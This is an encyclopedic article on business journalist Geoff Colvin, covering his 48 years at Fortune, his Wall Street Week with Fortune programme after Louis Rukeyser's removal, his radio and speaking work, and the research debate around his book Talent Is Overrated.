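# The career and books of Geoff Colvin

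## Education and 48 years at Fortune

Geoff Colvin is an American business journalist who worked at Fortune magazine from September 1978 until August 2026. His last title was senior editor at large, which means a senior writer who covers many subjects and does not run a department. Readers outside the magazine mostly know him for two management books, *Talent Is Overrated* (2008) and *Humans Are Underrated* (2015), though some will remember him from PBS or CBS Radio. He joined Fortune before he wrote the books or worked in broadcasting.

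Fortune is a business magazine, in print since 1930 and best known for the Fortune 500, its yearly ranking of the largest American companies by revenue. Henry Luce founded it after starting Time Inc. with Briton Hadden, and Time Inc. published it for most of Colvin's career. According to NYU Libraries' guide to the company's records, Luce kept the business side apart from the editors so that, in theory, advertisers could not influence what the magazines printed. This separation matters at Fortune because the companies it covers are often also its advertisers.

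### From South Dakota to the research desk

Colvin grew up in Vermillion, South Dakota. Most of what is public about his early life comes from him. He told Brian Lamb on C-SPAN's *Q&A* that his family left Vermillion when he was 14. He finished high school in Carbondale, Illinois, and majored in economics at Harvard. According to his Fortune author page, *Geoff Colvin*, he graduated with honours and later took an MBA at New York University's Stern School of Business. The page gives no year for either degree.

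At least one book review credits Colvin with a Harvard MBA. That looks like a confusion of Harvard with New York University, since a publication of NYU's Stern School introduced him as an alumnus in 2005, when he interviewed the executive Larry Bossidy for it.

Colvin joined Fortune as a researcher on 11 September 1978, according to *Geoff Colvin's lasting legacy at Fortune* (Sen, 2026), the magazine's farewell to him. Neither the farewell nor the author page gives dates for his promotions between researcher and editorial director. He was editorial director during his years on public television, 2002 to 2005, but the Stern interview of spring 2005 already calls him senior editor at large, so his title probably changed at about that time.

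In those earlier years Colvin also worked on a book that his publicity rarely lists among his own, *The World of Time Inc.: The Intimate History of a Changing Enterprise, 1960–1980*. It is the third volume of a company history that Luce commissioned in 1964, with instructions to its author "to be candid, truthful, and to suppress nothing relevant", according to Time, the company's own newsmagazine. Robert Elson wrote the first two volumes. The third is by Curtis Prendergast "with Geoffrey Colvin", and Robert Lubar edited it.

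The third volume of *Time Inc* was almost certainly published in 1986. NYU Libraries' *Editor-in-Chief Hedley Donovan Files* gives that year in a full citation, and the Los Angeles Times reviewed the book that February in *The World of Time Inc* (1986). Kirkus Reviews instead lists a release date of 30 January 1985. One university library catalogues all three volumes together as Elson, Prendergast and Colvin (1968), *Time Inc*, although Colvin joined the company ten years after that date.

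The volume follows Time Inc. from 1960, when it published magazines and little else, to 1980, when it also owned Home Box Office (HBO), cable television networks, the Book of the Month Club and a large lumber business. The Los Angeles Times reviewer called the series the official corporate history and thought Elson had a livelier time because he had Luce to write about. Sen describes Colvin as a great authority on Luce and cites this book. But Luce died in 1967, about a third of the way into the period it covers, so most of that period concerns the company after his death. Colvin later returned to the subject of HBO.

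### Three features

In his last week, Colvin told the newsroom about the pep talk he gives himself before starting an article. According to Sen, he reminds himself that technology companies have spent billions on capturing people's attention, then asks what "makes you think anyone is going to read your pathetic article". He tries to win readers with openings that tend to start from an object or an occasion and reach the finance later, such as a replica of the Iron Throne from *Game of Thrones* in AT&T's lobby, or Warren Buffett going downstairs in an Omaha bank to open his safe-deposit box.

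In the farewell, Lee Clifford, an executive editor, named two features that were Colvin's own favourites, on General Motors and AT&T. Sen added one on Hollywood, which she had edited.

The GM feature, "Mary Barra's (unexpected) opportunity", ran in the issue of 6 October 2014, nine months after Barra became chief executive and during a scandal over the company's defective ignition switches. A companion piece, *5 things you probably don't know about Mary Barra* (Fairchild and Colvin, 2014), put the recalls at more than 29 million vehicles and the deaths linked to the switches at 19 or more. Colvin asked whether a new chief executive could use a disaster of that size to change how the company worked. The feature's title, cited in Huddleston (2014), reflects his argument that the crisis had given Barra an opportunity she would not have had in a calmer first year.

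Part of the evidence was Barra's own account of what she expected from staff. GM Authority's *Fortune Magazine Highlights The Organizational Opportunities For GM CEO Mary Barra* (2014) quotes her as saying that change was required and that people had to hold themselves and others accountable for it. This was a statement of intent, but little other evidence could have existed in 2014.

Ten years later, Fortune (2024) concluded that the opportunity had been real. It credited the recall crisis with giving Barra the momentum to reform GM's culture and reorganise the company for electric vehicles, and judged GM's finances to be their strongest since its 2009 bankruptcy. Of the 55 women then running Fortune 500 companies, nine, including Barra, had been chief executive for at least a decade. Looking back at Colvin's profile in *A CEO whose leadership was forged in crisis*, Raymond (2025) noted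 that Barra had topped Fortune's list of the most powerful women in business for the fifth time that year. All of this fits what Colvin wrote, but it comes from the magazine that published his profile. GM's culture, which Barra had set out to change, is also harder to check than its finances.

AT&T is a better test because Colvin wrote about it twice and the outcome later became clear. The phone company bought the satellite broadcaster DirecTV for $67 billion in 2015 and Time Warner, the owner of HBO, CNN and Warner Bros., for $104 billion in 2018. In *AT&T Has Become a New Kind of Media Giant*, Colvin (2019) asked whether AT&T's chief executive, Randall Stephenson, could turn a phone business that had stopped growing into a rival to Netflix.

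Colvin set out Stephenson's case at length. If phone networks were going to carry mainly video, profits might shift from network owners to the owners of the shows, so AT&T needed to own some. Exclusive programmes would also keep phone customers from leaving. John Donovan, who ran the phone and DirecTV businesses, said that with 153 million subscribers, cutting the rate of departures by a tenth of a percentage point was worth a billion dollars. AT&T's customer data would also let it aim advertisements at particular households, for which the company claimed marketers were paying four times the usual rate.

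AT&T owed more than $200 billion, counting leases. Its core businesses had produced about $44 billion in cash the year before. It spent $21 billion of that on capital investment and $13 billion on dividends, which left about $10 billion to put toward the debt. Over two years, revenue had fallen in wireless, landlines, broadband and DirecTV, which together made up 71% of the total. The shares stood at around $30, no higher than eight years earlier and below the $43 they had reached in the summer of 2016, shortly before the Time Warner deal.

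Colvin also cited critics of the plan. Craig Moffett, a telecom analyst, argued that AT&T had bought DirecTV because regulators would let it, which is a poor way to choose a strategy. He also pointed out that AT&T had promised during its antitrust trial not to keep Time Warner's programmes to itself, which removed much of the reason for owning them. Roger Martin, a consultant who had previously advised Verizon, compared content budgets. Analysts expected Disney to spend $21 billion that year, Netflix $15 billion and AT&T $14 billion. Martin thought AT&T would lose to Disney and Netflix on content and would not beat Verizon on 5G either.

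Colvin did not say whether the strategy would succeed. He conceded that the sceptics might be relying on outdated assumptions, but qualified this by noting that any rival could rent a wireless network. When the hedge fund Elliott Management took a $3.2 billion stake that September and attacked the strategy, Fortune (2019) summarised his May article as arguing that the odds were against success. Colvin had leaned that way but had not gone that far. He had also written that Stephenson, at 59, had time to see the plan through, which proved wrong within a year.

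After AT&T announced in April 2020 that Stephenson would retire early, Colvin (2020) concluded in *It's judgment day for AT&T CEO Randall Stephenson* that Stephenson "has lost his case". He based this mostly on how investors had responded. AT&T's shares had never returned to their level before the Time Warner announcement, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 30%. On the morning Elliott published its 23-page letter against Stephenson's management, investors had added $12 billion to the company's value within minutes. Colvin wrote that Stephenson would be a hero after all if HBO Max, the delayed streaming service, drew large numbers of customers to AT&T's network.

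AT&T gave up thirteen months later. It had begun selling its media holdings to reduce its debt, according to *Acquisition of Time Warner by AT&T*, and in May 2021 it agreed to spin off the former Time Warner to Discovery, a cable company. UC San Diego dates the resulting merger to 2022. The 2020 judgement therefore held up, and the debt that Colvin had set out in 2019 drove the retreat. Moffett and Martin saw the problem first, although Clifford's tribute credits Colvin with seeing trends "before anyone else". Colvin found the two of them and presented their objections alongside the numbers and Stephenson's replies.

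The last of the three, *The Oscars make it clear* (Colvin, 2026), also discusses Warner Bros. and HBO. Writing just after Paramount had outbid Netflix for Warner Bros. Discovery, Colvin asked why it should matter if films are made in Atlanta or Dublin instead of Los Angeles. He answered with the idea of an "industry cluster", which he takes from Michael Porter of Harvard Business School. A cluster is a place where an unusual number of the best people and companies in one trade have gathered. Newcomers there pick up knowledge and contacts that distant competitors cannot match, and their success attracts more newcomers. Colvin argued that this also works in reverse. Once crews and writers scatter, nobody is there to teach the craft, and the rest have less reason to stay.

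Filming days in Los Angeles fell 46%, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, and about 41,000 workers left the industry there between 2022 and 2024. None of the ten films nominated for Best Picture was made on Hollywood's own stages and lots. The testimony is more telling than these figures because it shows that experienced workers are ceasing to train new ones. Jason Lazarcheck, a television writer who arrived in 2008, started on the Lifetime cable series *Army Wives*, when most shows ran to 22 or 23 episodes a season. He stayed through filming, and the head of the show taught him the whole job. Streaming series may run to four or five episodes, and the writers have usually left before filming starts.

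Colvin traced the cause to the way Netflix gets paid. Of every $15 that a subscriber paid for HBO, the cable company kept $5. Netflix kept all of what its subscribers paid, and it learned what each customer watched and skipped. It also pays writers and actors a lump sum in advance. The studios had paid them a share of a hit's earnings for years afterwards, which supported them between jobs.

Some of this evidence is weak. The years from 2022 to 2025 included strikes by writers and actors that lasted almost five months and a slowdown in streaming companies' spending, so a count of filming days can't show whether the cluster is breaking up or in a bad slump. Ten nominated films are a small sample, and Marvel had been shooting in the Atlanta area for years. Colvin wavers between saying that Hollywood "is disintegrating" and that its upward cycle "seems to be reversing". The more cautious wording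 fits the figures better.

### Retirement, and articles dated after it

Colvin retired in the first week of August 2026, a month short of 48 years at the magazine. *Fortune's Colvin retiring after 48 years* (Roush, 2026), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, quotes his own summary from LinkedIn, that he had been "endlessly fascinated by change and disruption". Its description of him as "one of America's sharpest and most respected commentators" comes word for word from Fortune's own author page, as does the statement that he is the author of three books. That count includes only the books he wrote alone. The Time Inc. history and a 2003 book on customers, written with Larry Selden, bring the total to five.

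Fortune's own pages can mislead readers about when he stopped. Its *About Us* page, an undated staff list, includes him as a senior editor at large. More confusingly, two articles under his byline are dated 1 December 2026, the day Warren Buffett died, and readers could easily mistake them for new work.

Neither is good evidence of that. Fortune ran Colvin's *How to invest like Warren Buffett* with an editor's note explaining that it was republishing earlier pieces in Buffett's honour. The original, *The Warren Buffett era is ending*, appeared in November 2025, and the reissue still describes Buffett as about to retire at 95.

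The other article, Colvin (2026), *Warren Buffett's secret to investing success*, opens with Buffett's death but reworks Colvin (2025), *The secret to Warren Buffett's stock-picking success*, published in May 2025. Both versions build on the same two visits to an Omaha bank and the same claim that Buffett's gift was for changing his mind, often in the same sentences. Somebody revised the text in 2026, because Berkshire Hathaway's average yearly gain changes from 19.9% through 2024 to 19.7% through 2025. The byline alone doesn't show who. Colvin may have made the changes, perhaps before he left, since magazines often prepare obituaries of the very old in advance, or an editor may have made them on the day Buffett died.

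## Wall Street Week with Fortune, radio and public speaking

Colvin was Fortune's editorial director when he became a television host on *Wall Street Week*. Louis Rukeyser, a former newspaperman, had presented the programme on Friday evenings for 32 years, starting in November 1970. He opened with what he described as a stand-up comedy routine about economics, then talked about the market with a panel of investment professionals. Maryland Public Television (MPT), a station in Owings Mills, made the programme with Rukeyser's own company. PBS distributed it, but each public station decided whether to show it, which later helped Rukeyser.

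### Rukeyser's removal

In March 2002 MPT announced *Wall Street Week with Fortune*, a co-production with the magazine, and named Colvin as one of two hosts. TVWeek's *At Press Time* (2002) reported that Fortune would not underwrite the programme, which would have meant paying towards it in return for an on-air credit. Jeff Hankin, an MPT vice president, promised more information and a programme that looked more like the news.

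MPT offered Rukeyser the lesser role of senior commentator. "I decided I didn't want to have anything further to do with them," AccessWDUN quoted him as saying. He planned to serve out his contract, which ran to the end of June. But on 22 March he opened the programme by telling viewers "I got ambushed", and asked them to write to their local stations in support of a new show he was planning. MPT then took him off the air. Reports differ on whether he quit or MPT fired him. Both are partly right, since he turned down the new job and then lost the old one. Engle (2002), in *Rukeyser fans urge Public TV to air new show of ousted host*, blamed his removal on the "dirty laundry" he had aired.

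Rukeyser gave his side to Larry King two weeks later, in CNN's *Interview With Louis Rukeyser* (2002). He said he had joined a conference call on 20 March expecting to discuss changes, and learned that MPT had already signed a contract with Fortune. He also said that neither MPT nor PBS had ever made him a concrete suggestion. King read out replies from PBS managers, who said that talks about refreshing the programme had gone on for several years, that they had wanted Rukeyser to stay in a visible role, and that his on-air announcement of a rival show had made this impossible. Rukeyser's account partly supports them. He said MPT had told him that PBS was talking about reinventing many of its programmes, and that he had asked for details but never received them. So he knew PBS wanted a change, but apparently didn't know that MPT was negotiating with Fortune.

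The two sides also disagreed about whether the programme had lost viewers. PBS said its average rating had fallen from 3.8 to 1.6 in twenty years. Rukeyser answered with Nielsen figures from the Wall Street Journal showing 2.7 million viewers in November 2001, against 2.8 million four years earlier. These claims could both be true if the audience shrank in the 1980s and early 1990s and then held steady. PBS also wanted younger viewers. It said the average investor was 48. Rukeyser was 69, but PBS denied that his age was a factor.

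Many viewers took Rukeyser's side. The station in Sacramento alone received 400 complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bulls and Bears on Rukeyser's Departure*, and his 22 most frequent guests boycotted the successor. Some critics thought he was protecting a business in newsletters, speeches and cruise lectures worth at least $20 million a year, and investors who expected the market to fall complained that he had never wanted to hear from them. The stopgap hosts MPT found for the next Friday included Marshall Loeb, a 72-year-old former managing editor of Fortune, and an 84-year-old former stockbroker, choices that weakened the argument about youth. Colvin hardly figures in the dispute. Rukeyser aimed his anger at MPT and PBS, and told King that he had nothing against the new show.

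By 19 April Rukeyser was back on the air with *Louis Rukeyser's Wall Street* on CNBC, the financial cable channel. He also arranged for public stations to show it at weekends. About four weeks after MPT's relaunch, 158 of the 349 PBS stations were carrying Rukeyser's show, according to an Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian. MPT's programme was on 315, but three of its four largest underwriters had left.

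### The first edition

Colvin and his co-host, Karen Gibbs, a former business correspondent for Fox News, went on the air on 28 June 2002. Moore, in *Highlights for the week ahead in TV*, had expected the show to be brisk, full of facts and much like other market coverage. That week's news gave them a subject, as regulators had charged the phone company WorldCom with massive fraud, Xerox had found more improper accounting, and the cable company Adelphia had filed for bankruptcy.

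Speech-recognition software produced the archived transcript, American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Wall Street Week With Fortune*, which has no speaker names. Guests often addressed the hosts as "Jeff" or "Karen" when answering, so it is usually possible to tell who asked what. The hosts began with their own opinions and promised viewers a debate in place of "some watered down compromise". One host, probably Colvin because the speaker had just referred to Karen by name, called the collapse of confidence a complete system failure. The other suspected more than a few bad apples but thought most American managers were honest.

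Their main guest was Robert Rubin, the former Treasury secretary, by then a director of Citigroup. Colvin asked him how investors who were frightened should think about the market. Rubin told them to start from the long-run prospects of the American economy, which he thought very favourable. When asked how long that meant, he said more than a couple of years. He thought the recovery that most forecasters expected was about as likely as something more difficult.

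Colvin's sharpest question concerned Citigroup, where Rubin was a director. Citigroup owned Salomon Smith Barney, one of the firms whose analysts were suspected of recommending shares to please investment-banking clients, and Colvin asked why people should trust its advice. Rubin gave no real answer. He asked to leave Citigroup out of it, called the conflict between research and banking manageable, and said the position of accountants was the far more central problem. Gibbs then asked about quarterly earnings, and neither host went back to Citigroup.

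Colvin also told Gibbs that anyone with a mutual fund or a pension might have owned WorldCom shares without knowing it. The company, once worth $160 billion, was now worth little or nothing, and California's public employees' pension fund had lost $565 million on WorldCom stock and bonds.

Two investors followed. James Barrow bought unpopular shares, such as those of tobacco and oil companies. Jim Chanos was a short seller, who profits when share prices fall, and had been early to recognise Enron's deception. Colvin made both men say whether they would still make the same trades that day, which was useful to viewers. When Chanos criticised cable companies for quoting earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, one of the hosts translated the phrase as "earnings before a whole lot of things that make earnings smaller".

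Chanos also said he could not think of one major fraud at a large public company that outside auditors had uncovered in ten years. The programme's only corporate underwriter that evening appears to have been the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche. The software garbled the name, but the slogan matches the firm's credit in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Wall $treet Week with Louis Rukeyser; Final Show*.

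Fortune's role in the content became clearer a week later, in the edition of 5 July, preserved by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting as *Wall Street Week With Fortune; 0102*. The magazine had reviewed the stock ratings of 2,900 analysts and chosen an "all-star" team, whose members came on to recommend shares. The hosts promised to report later on how the picks performed. WNED in Buffalo dropped the programme for Rukeyser's, and its broadcast director, Ron Santora, told the public broadcasting newspaper Current that the magazine's editorial role had put him off.

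### Field reports and cancellation

In the autumn of 2003 the programme moved away from the studio and from Wall Street. Larry Moscow, the executive producer, said his core audience was people saving for retirement and their children's college fees, who were furious about the scandals that had shrunk their savings. In his introduction on 7 November, Colvin told viewers that many of the people they trusted with their money "put their interests ahead of yours in direct violation of their sworn duties". Gibbs then followed a single trade through the New York Stock Exchange. She pointed out three middlemen who earned commissions on it and explained "trading ahead", the improper practice of dealing before a customer's order to make extra profit. Three weeks earlier she had taken the subway to Astoria, in Queens, to report on businesses owned by immigrants.

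These details come from Current's *Worlds away from Rukeyser's Wall Street*. The article is undated, but it places the 2002 relaunch "last year", and 7 November fell on a Friday in 2003.

Stations still moved the programme despite the change. WNET in New York moved it an hour later to make room for *Now With Bill Moyers*, according to TVWeek's *'Wall Street Week' Sees Downturn, Gets Berth Bump* (2004), and Oregon's stations moved it to 10 p.m. The programme was averaging a rating below 1.0 in Oregon, where Moyers drew 3.5. Its underwriters by then were Nuveen Investments, Wausau Insurance and Maryland's department of business development.

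Rukeyser was ill by this time. He made his last CNBC appearance on 31 October 2003, according to the Television Academy's *Louis Rukeyser* (2006), and his show there ended in December 2004. MPT cancelled *Wall Street Week with Fortune* three months later. Its last edition was due on 24 June 2005, three years after the first.

Larry Unger, MPT's chief operating officer, said the format had run its course. In Broadcasting & Cable's *Wall Street Week Ends*, he said underwriters were "less inclined to target investors and market watchers" with a weekly public television series. MPT's executives also pointed to the Internet, where people could now get financial advice, according to the Associated Press report in News On 6's *PBS financial program 'Wall $treet Week' canceled after 35 years* (2005). TVWeek's *'Wall Street Week' to End Its Run June 24* (2005) blamed the removal of Rukeyser, which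 it called disastrous. It said the new version drove away loyal viewers and never caught on with younger ones, and that many former guests refused to appear.

The timing favours TVWeek's explanation, at least for the start of the trouble. Three of the four largest underwriters left within about four months of Rukeyser's removal, which is too soon for the main cause to be a slow change in how Americans get financial advice. Unger's explanation better fits the later years, when MPT had to find replacements during a run of financial scandals. But MPT had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that left out its own decision to remove Rukeyser.

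The audience figures are hard to compare, because people counted different things over different periods.

| Programme and period | Weekly audience | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rukeyser on PBS, 1982 | 5 million (estimate) | Los Angeles Times, March 2002 |
| Rukeyser on PBS, November 2001 | 2.7 million | Rukeyser on CNN, April 2002 |
| Rukeyser on PBS, early 2002 | about 2 million | Los Angeles Times, March 2002 |
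| Rukeyser on PBS, before his removal | 1.7 million | Southeast Missourian, summer 2002 |
| Rukeyser on PBS, "long reign" | 1.9 million | TVWeek, January 2004 |
| Rukeyser on PBS, at its height | 1.5 million | News On 6, March 2005 |
| With Fortune, first four weeks | barely 1 million | Southeast Missourian, summer 2002 |
| With Fortune, July 2002 to June 2003 | 1.3 million | MPT in Current, late 2003 |
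| With Fortune, four ratings periods, November 2002 to July 2003 | 723,000 to 1.01 million | PubTV Online in Current, late 2003 |
| With Fortune, around the end of 2003 | under half of 1.9 million | TVWeek, January 2004 |
| With Fortune, at cancellation | about 1 million | News On 6, March 2005 |

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing homes with people. A rating is the percentage of homes with a television that watch a programme. The United States had roughly 105 million such homes in 2002, so the 1.6 rating PBS gave for Rukeyser means about 1.7 million homes. In many of them, more than one person watches. The figure of 1.5 million "at its height" is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

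Most estimates gave Colvin and Gibbs about a million viewers throughout their programme's run. CNBC counted more than 900,000 for Rukeyser in 2003, including viewers on public stations. Together with MPT's 1.3 million, that was about as many viewers as Rukeyser alone had in early 2002, although some people may have watched both programmes. The old audience seems mostly to have split between the two, and MPT's programme did not obviously gain viewers when its rival closed.

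### CBS Radio

Colvin's radio work lasted far longer than his television programme. He recorded "Inside Business", a 90-second segment for the CBS Radio Network, on subjects such as six-second advertisements and why a housing boom would not lift the rest of the economy. In *Listen to This*, his speaking agent D'Amelio (2013) said he had been recording it for 27 years, which puts the start at about 1986.

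His Fortune author page credits him with more than 15,000 broadcasts and seven million listeners a week. The first number is hard to reconcile with the magazine's farewell, in which Sen mentions five broadcasts a week. At that rate, or 260 a year, he would have made about 10,400 from 1986 to his retirement. Speakers Spotlight, a speakers' bureau, says he made the 15,000 broadcasts "since 1995", but the same rate would give only about 8,000.

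An older version of the Fortune biography, copied on the website Heroic, credits Colvin with "over 10,000" broadcasts and two books, so it probably dates from before *Humans Are Underrated* came out in 2015. Five broadcasts a week from 1986 would have totaled about 7,500 by then, so the count was already too high for that schedule. Colvin may have recorded more than one segment a day in some years, or somebody may have counted repeats, but there is no direct evidence for either.

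Both versions give an audience of seven million, although the number of broadcasts rose by half between them. The audience figure probably dates from before 2015 and was never updated, and neither version cites a ratings service for it.

### Moderating and paid talks

Colvin also worked on stage, for Fortune and for hire. A biography on the book-summary site Summary.com calls him the regular lead moderator of the Fortune Global Forum, the magazine's conference for heads of large companies. A photograph in Sen's farewell shows him on a panel at the forum in San Francisco in November 2015, but it doesn't establish how often he led the event.

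The main evidence for his paid talks is advertising. Speakers Spotlight offered him on leadership, globalisation, corporate governance, the economy and several other subjects, and claimed that he had addressed hundreds of audiences on six continents. It also listed people he had interviewed, including Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen, Henry Kissinger and Warren Buffett. Sen gives a shorter list, and only Bill Gates appears on both. PLUS, an association for the professional liability insurance trade, promoted him to its members with many of the same sentences, so the two pages should count as one source. Neither page gives his fees or names the companies that hired him, so it is unclear whether he ever took money from a company he also wrote about.

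Colvin's books helped promote his talks. BigSpeak, another bureau, advertised three of them alongside a lecture whose message was that successful companies "stop protecting the past and start inventing the future" sooner than their competitors. PLUS tied his appearance to *Humans Are Underrated*, which it traced to an article he had written for Fortune about whether machines would leave people any work.

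## Talent Is Overrated and the other management books

Colvin's first management book, *Angel Customers and Demon Customers*, came out in 2003, while he was on public television. He wrote it with Larry Selden of Columbia Business School, and they told companies to calculate the profit from each customer. That profit is what the customer pays, minus the cost of the goods, the cost of serving that customer and a charge for the capital tied up in doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two customers each spend $1,000 a year on goods that cost the company $600. The first needs $100 of service and ties up $1,000 of capital, which costs 10% a year, so the company makes $200. The second returns many purchases, costs $350 to serve and ties up $1,500 of capital, which costs $150, so the company loses $100. Without the charge for capital, he would appear to bring in $50. It is hard to decide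 which costs belong to which customer. Dropping the second customer saves the $350 only if the company can then spend less on its returns desk.

Five years later, in *Talent Is Overrated*, Colvin asked why a few people become extraordinarily good at what they do.

### From a cover story to a book

Penguin Random House, which published *Talent Is Overrated* on 16 October 2008, describes it as an expansion of a Fortune cover story. Colvin began that article, *What it takes to be great* (2006), by disagreeing with Warren Buffett, who had told Fortune that he was "wired at birth to allocate capital". Colvin argued that nobody is born with a gift for a particular job, and that "talent has little or nothing to do with greatness". He defined talent as an innate ability to do one specific activity especially well, which leaves out intelligence, motivation and personality. This definition makes his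 claim easier to defend than it sounds, because somebody could inherit a quick mind and a strong drive to work and still have no talent in Colvin's sense.

He credited great performance to deliberate practice, an idea he took from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. Colvin gave it four features:

- It aims explicitly at improving performance.
- It reaches for goals just beyond what the person can already do.
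- It provides feedback on results.
- It involves a great deal of repetition.

The book's own list also includes that such practice is highly demanding and isn't much fun, according to a reader's *Review of 'Talent Is Overrated' on 'Goodreads'*. In the article, Colvin used golf as his example. Hitting a bucket of balls doesn't count, but hitting an eight-iron 300 times does if the golfer tries to leave 80% of the balls within 20 feet of the pin, adjusts after each result, and keeps this up for hours every day.

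Colvin also cited a "ten-year rule", that even the most accomplished people need about a decade of hard work to become world-class. He thought the chess player Bobby Fischer fitted the rule, having studied intensively for nine years before he became a grandmaster. Ericsson had listed Fischer, who was a year short, among the few exceptions.

One of Colvin's main cases was Tiger Woods, who looks like a natural. Woods's father introduced him to golf at 18 months and encouraged him to practise intensively, so he had at least 15 years of practice behind him when he won the U.S. Amateur Championship at 18, the youngest player to do so. He went on practising for hours a day and rebuilt his swing twice. In Xconomy's interview *Who Needs Talent?*, Colvin put the start earlier, saying Woods had a club in his hands at nine months. Colvin concluded that nobody in the history of golf had been better prepared.

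Believers in talent could tell much the same story. A small child who is unusually good with a golf club will probably get more coaching and want more of it. Colvin also had no comparison group of children who started just as early and grew up to be ordinary golfers. The example of Jerry Rice, the American football player, has a similar problem. Fifteen teams passed him over as too slow, and he practised so hard that players who tried to keep up got sick. The scouts clearly misjudged him, but their mistake doesn't show whether he had other advantages besides his work habits.

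Colvin explained to Fortune's readers how they could practise business. Presenting, negotiating and reading financial statements are easy to rehearse. Judgement under uncertainty is harder, so he told readers to use their jobs as practice. They should start each task aiming to get better at it, pay attention to how they are doing it, and ask several people for feedback afterwards. He quoted Steve Kerr of Goldman Sachs, who compared working without feedback to bowling through a curtain that hangs down to knee level. Readers should also keep building a mental model of their company and industry, as Colvin thought Andy Grove had done at Intel.

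Colvin applied the idea to whole companies too. He and Malcolm Gladwell, whose *Outliers* appeared that same autumn, both held up General Electric, Goldman Sachs and Procter & Gamble as models because they focused more on developing talent than on hiring it, according to Fortune's *Power point practice to be extraordinary* (2008). One passage, reproduced in the blog post *Is Talent Overrated?*, describes Jeffrey Immelt and Steven Ballmer, who later ran General Electric and Microsoft, as 22-year-olds at Procter & Gamble in 1978. They were supposed to be selling brownie mix but spent their afternoons throwing balls of paper into a bin. Still, the company had presumably seen enough promise in both men to hire them.

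### The Berlin violinists

The main study behind this argument is Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They recruited 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. The professors thought ten of them might have careers as international soloists, and ten more were good violinists from the same department. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and most were likely to become teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate each student's total.

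By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two Berlin orchestras had averaged 7,336 hours by the same age. Colvin instead gives the students' totals at age 20, rounded to 10,000, 7,500 and 5,000 hours.

The students also kept a diary for a week, which let Ericsson and colleagues check the students' estimates of their practice time. The top two groups thought they practised alone for 29.8 hours a week, but their diaries showed 24.3. The future teachers overestimated by a similar amount, so the comparison between groups was probably sound even though the totals were too high. The students' ratings of activities fit less well with the idea that deliberate practice isn't much fun. They rated practising alone 7.23 out of 10 for enjoyment, slightly above the average of 6.52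 for everything they rated, although they did find it hard work.

Students decided for themselves how much to practise, so the study can't separate cause from effect. Some may have practised more because they were already doing well. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only a relationship between practice and performance, but their theory went much further. They limited the role of inheritance, apart from traits such as height, to "general levels of activity and emotionality". This exception is significant because those traits could easily affect who is willing to practise for 7,000 hours. Colvin acknowledged this gap, writing that experts understood very little about why some people put in the work and others don't.

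### Later tests

In 2006 Colvin thought that sceptics' objections to deliberate practice went "to its edges rather than its center", and that the case for it was growing more solid with every study. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald's 2014 meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, challenged the central claim. It pooled 157 results from 88 earlier studies, covering 11,135 people, that recorded both how much people had practised and how well they performed. The paper named Colvin's book among the popular works that had spread Ericsson's findings.

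Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald estimated the share of the variance in performance that practice explains. Variance measures how widely people's results spread around the average, and squaring the correlation between practice and performance gives the share. Practice explained 12% overall, with 26% in games such as chess, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Their 2018 *Corrigendum* changed each figure by a point or two. These effects are substantial by the standards of psychology, at least outside education and the professions, but they are much too small to support the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between people.

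Practice also explained more of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past (20%) than when people logged their hours as they went along (5%). The logs should be more accurate, so some of the larger effects may come from how people remember their practice.

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) then repeated the Berlin study with three groups of violinists in Cleveland, 39 in all. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study. By age 18 the best violinists had practised for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the least accomplished for 4,558. The gap between the top two groups could easily be chance, but under Ericsson's theory the best should have practised more than the good. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared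 with 48% in Berlin, although the Berlin figure comes from combining the top two groups and comparing them with the third.

The groups had only thirteen people each. The Cleveland students had also entered many more competitions than the Berlin ones, and they may all have been so good that practice no longer distinguished the best from the others. But Colvin's claim was about greatness, so that explanation does little to defend it.

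### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson answered that his critics had counted the wrong kind of practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019), he and Kyle Harwell reserved the term "deliberate practice" for individual practice designed by a qualified teacher. They used "purposeful practice" for working alone towards one's own goals without such a teacher, and "naïve practice" for simply playing the game or doing the job. They complained that the 2014 totals included lectures for student nurses, team training sessions and, for some athletes, hours spent watching their sport on television.

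Ericsson and Harwell re-examined the pooled results and kept only the 14 that had a sound measure of performance and involved solitary or individually supervised practice aimed at improving it. Practice explained 29% of the variance in these results. Correcting for errors in people's memories and in the performance scores raised the figure to 61%. That correction depends heavily on their assumption that estimates of past practice have a reliability of only 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. When Macnamara and colleagues tried a similar correction, assuming a reliability of 0.8 for both measures, their overall figure rose from 12% to just 19%.

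The table sets the two analyses side by side. Ericsson and Harwell gave correlations for each field, squared here to make them comparable.

| Field | Results pooled in 2014 (people) | Share explained, 2014 | Corrected share | Ericsson and Harwell (results kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 (1,291) | 26% | 24% | 25% (5) |
| Music | 28 (1,259) | 21% | 23% | 50% (3) |
| Sports | 60 (2,633) | 18% | 20% | 34% (5) |
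| Education | 51 (5,631) | 4% | 5% | 10% (1) |
| Professions | 7 (321) | under 1% | 1% | no usable results |
| All fields | 157 (11,135) | 12% | 14% | 29% (14) |

The critics Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald replied in turn with *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), which gives the corrected shares. They found that Ericsson had sometimes defined deliberate practice as requiring a teacher and sometimes let performers design their own. They also found that he was now rejecting studies he had once cited as evidence for it, including several of his own.

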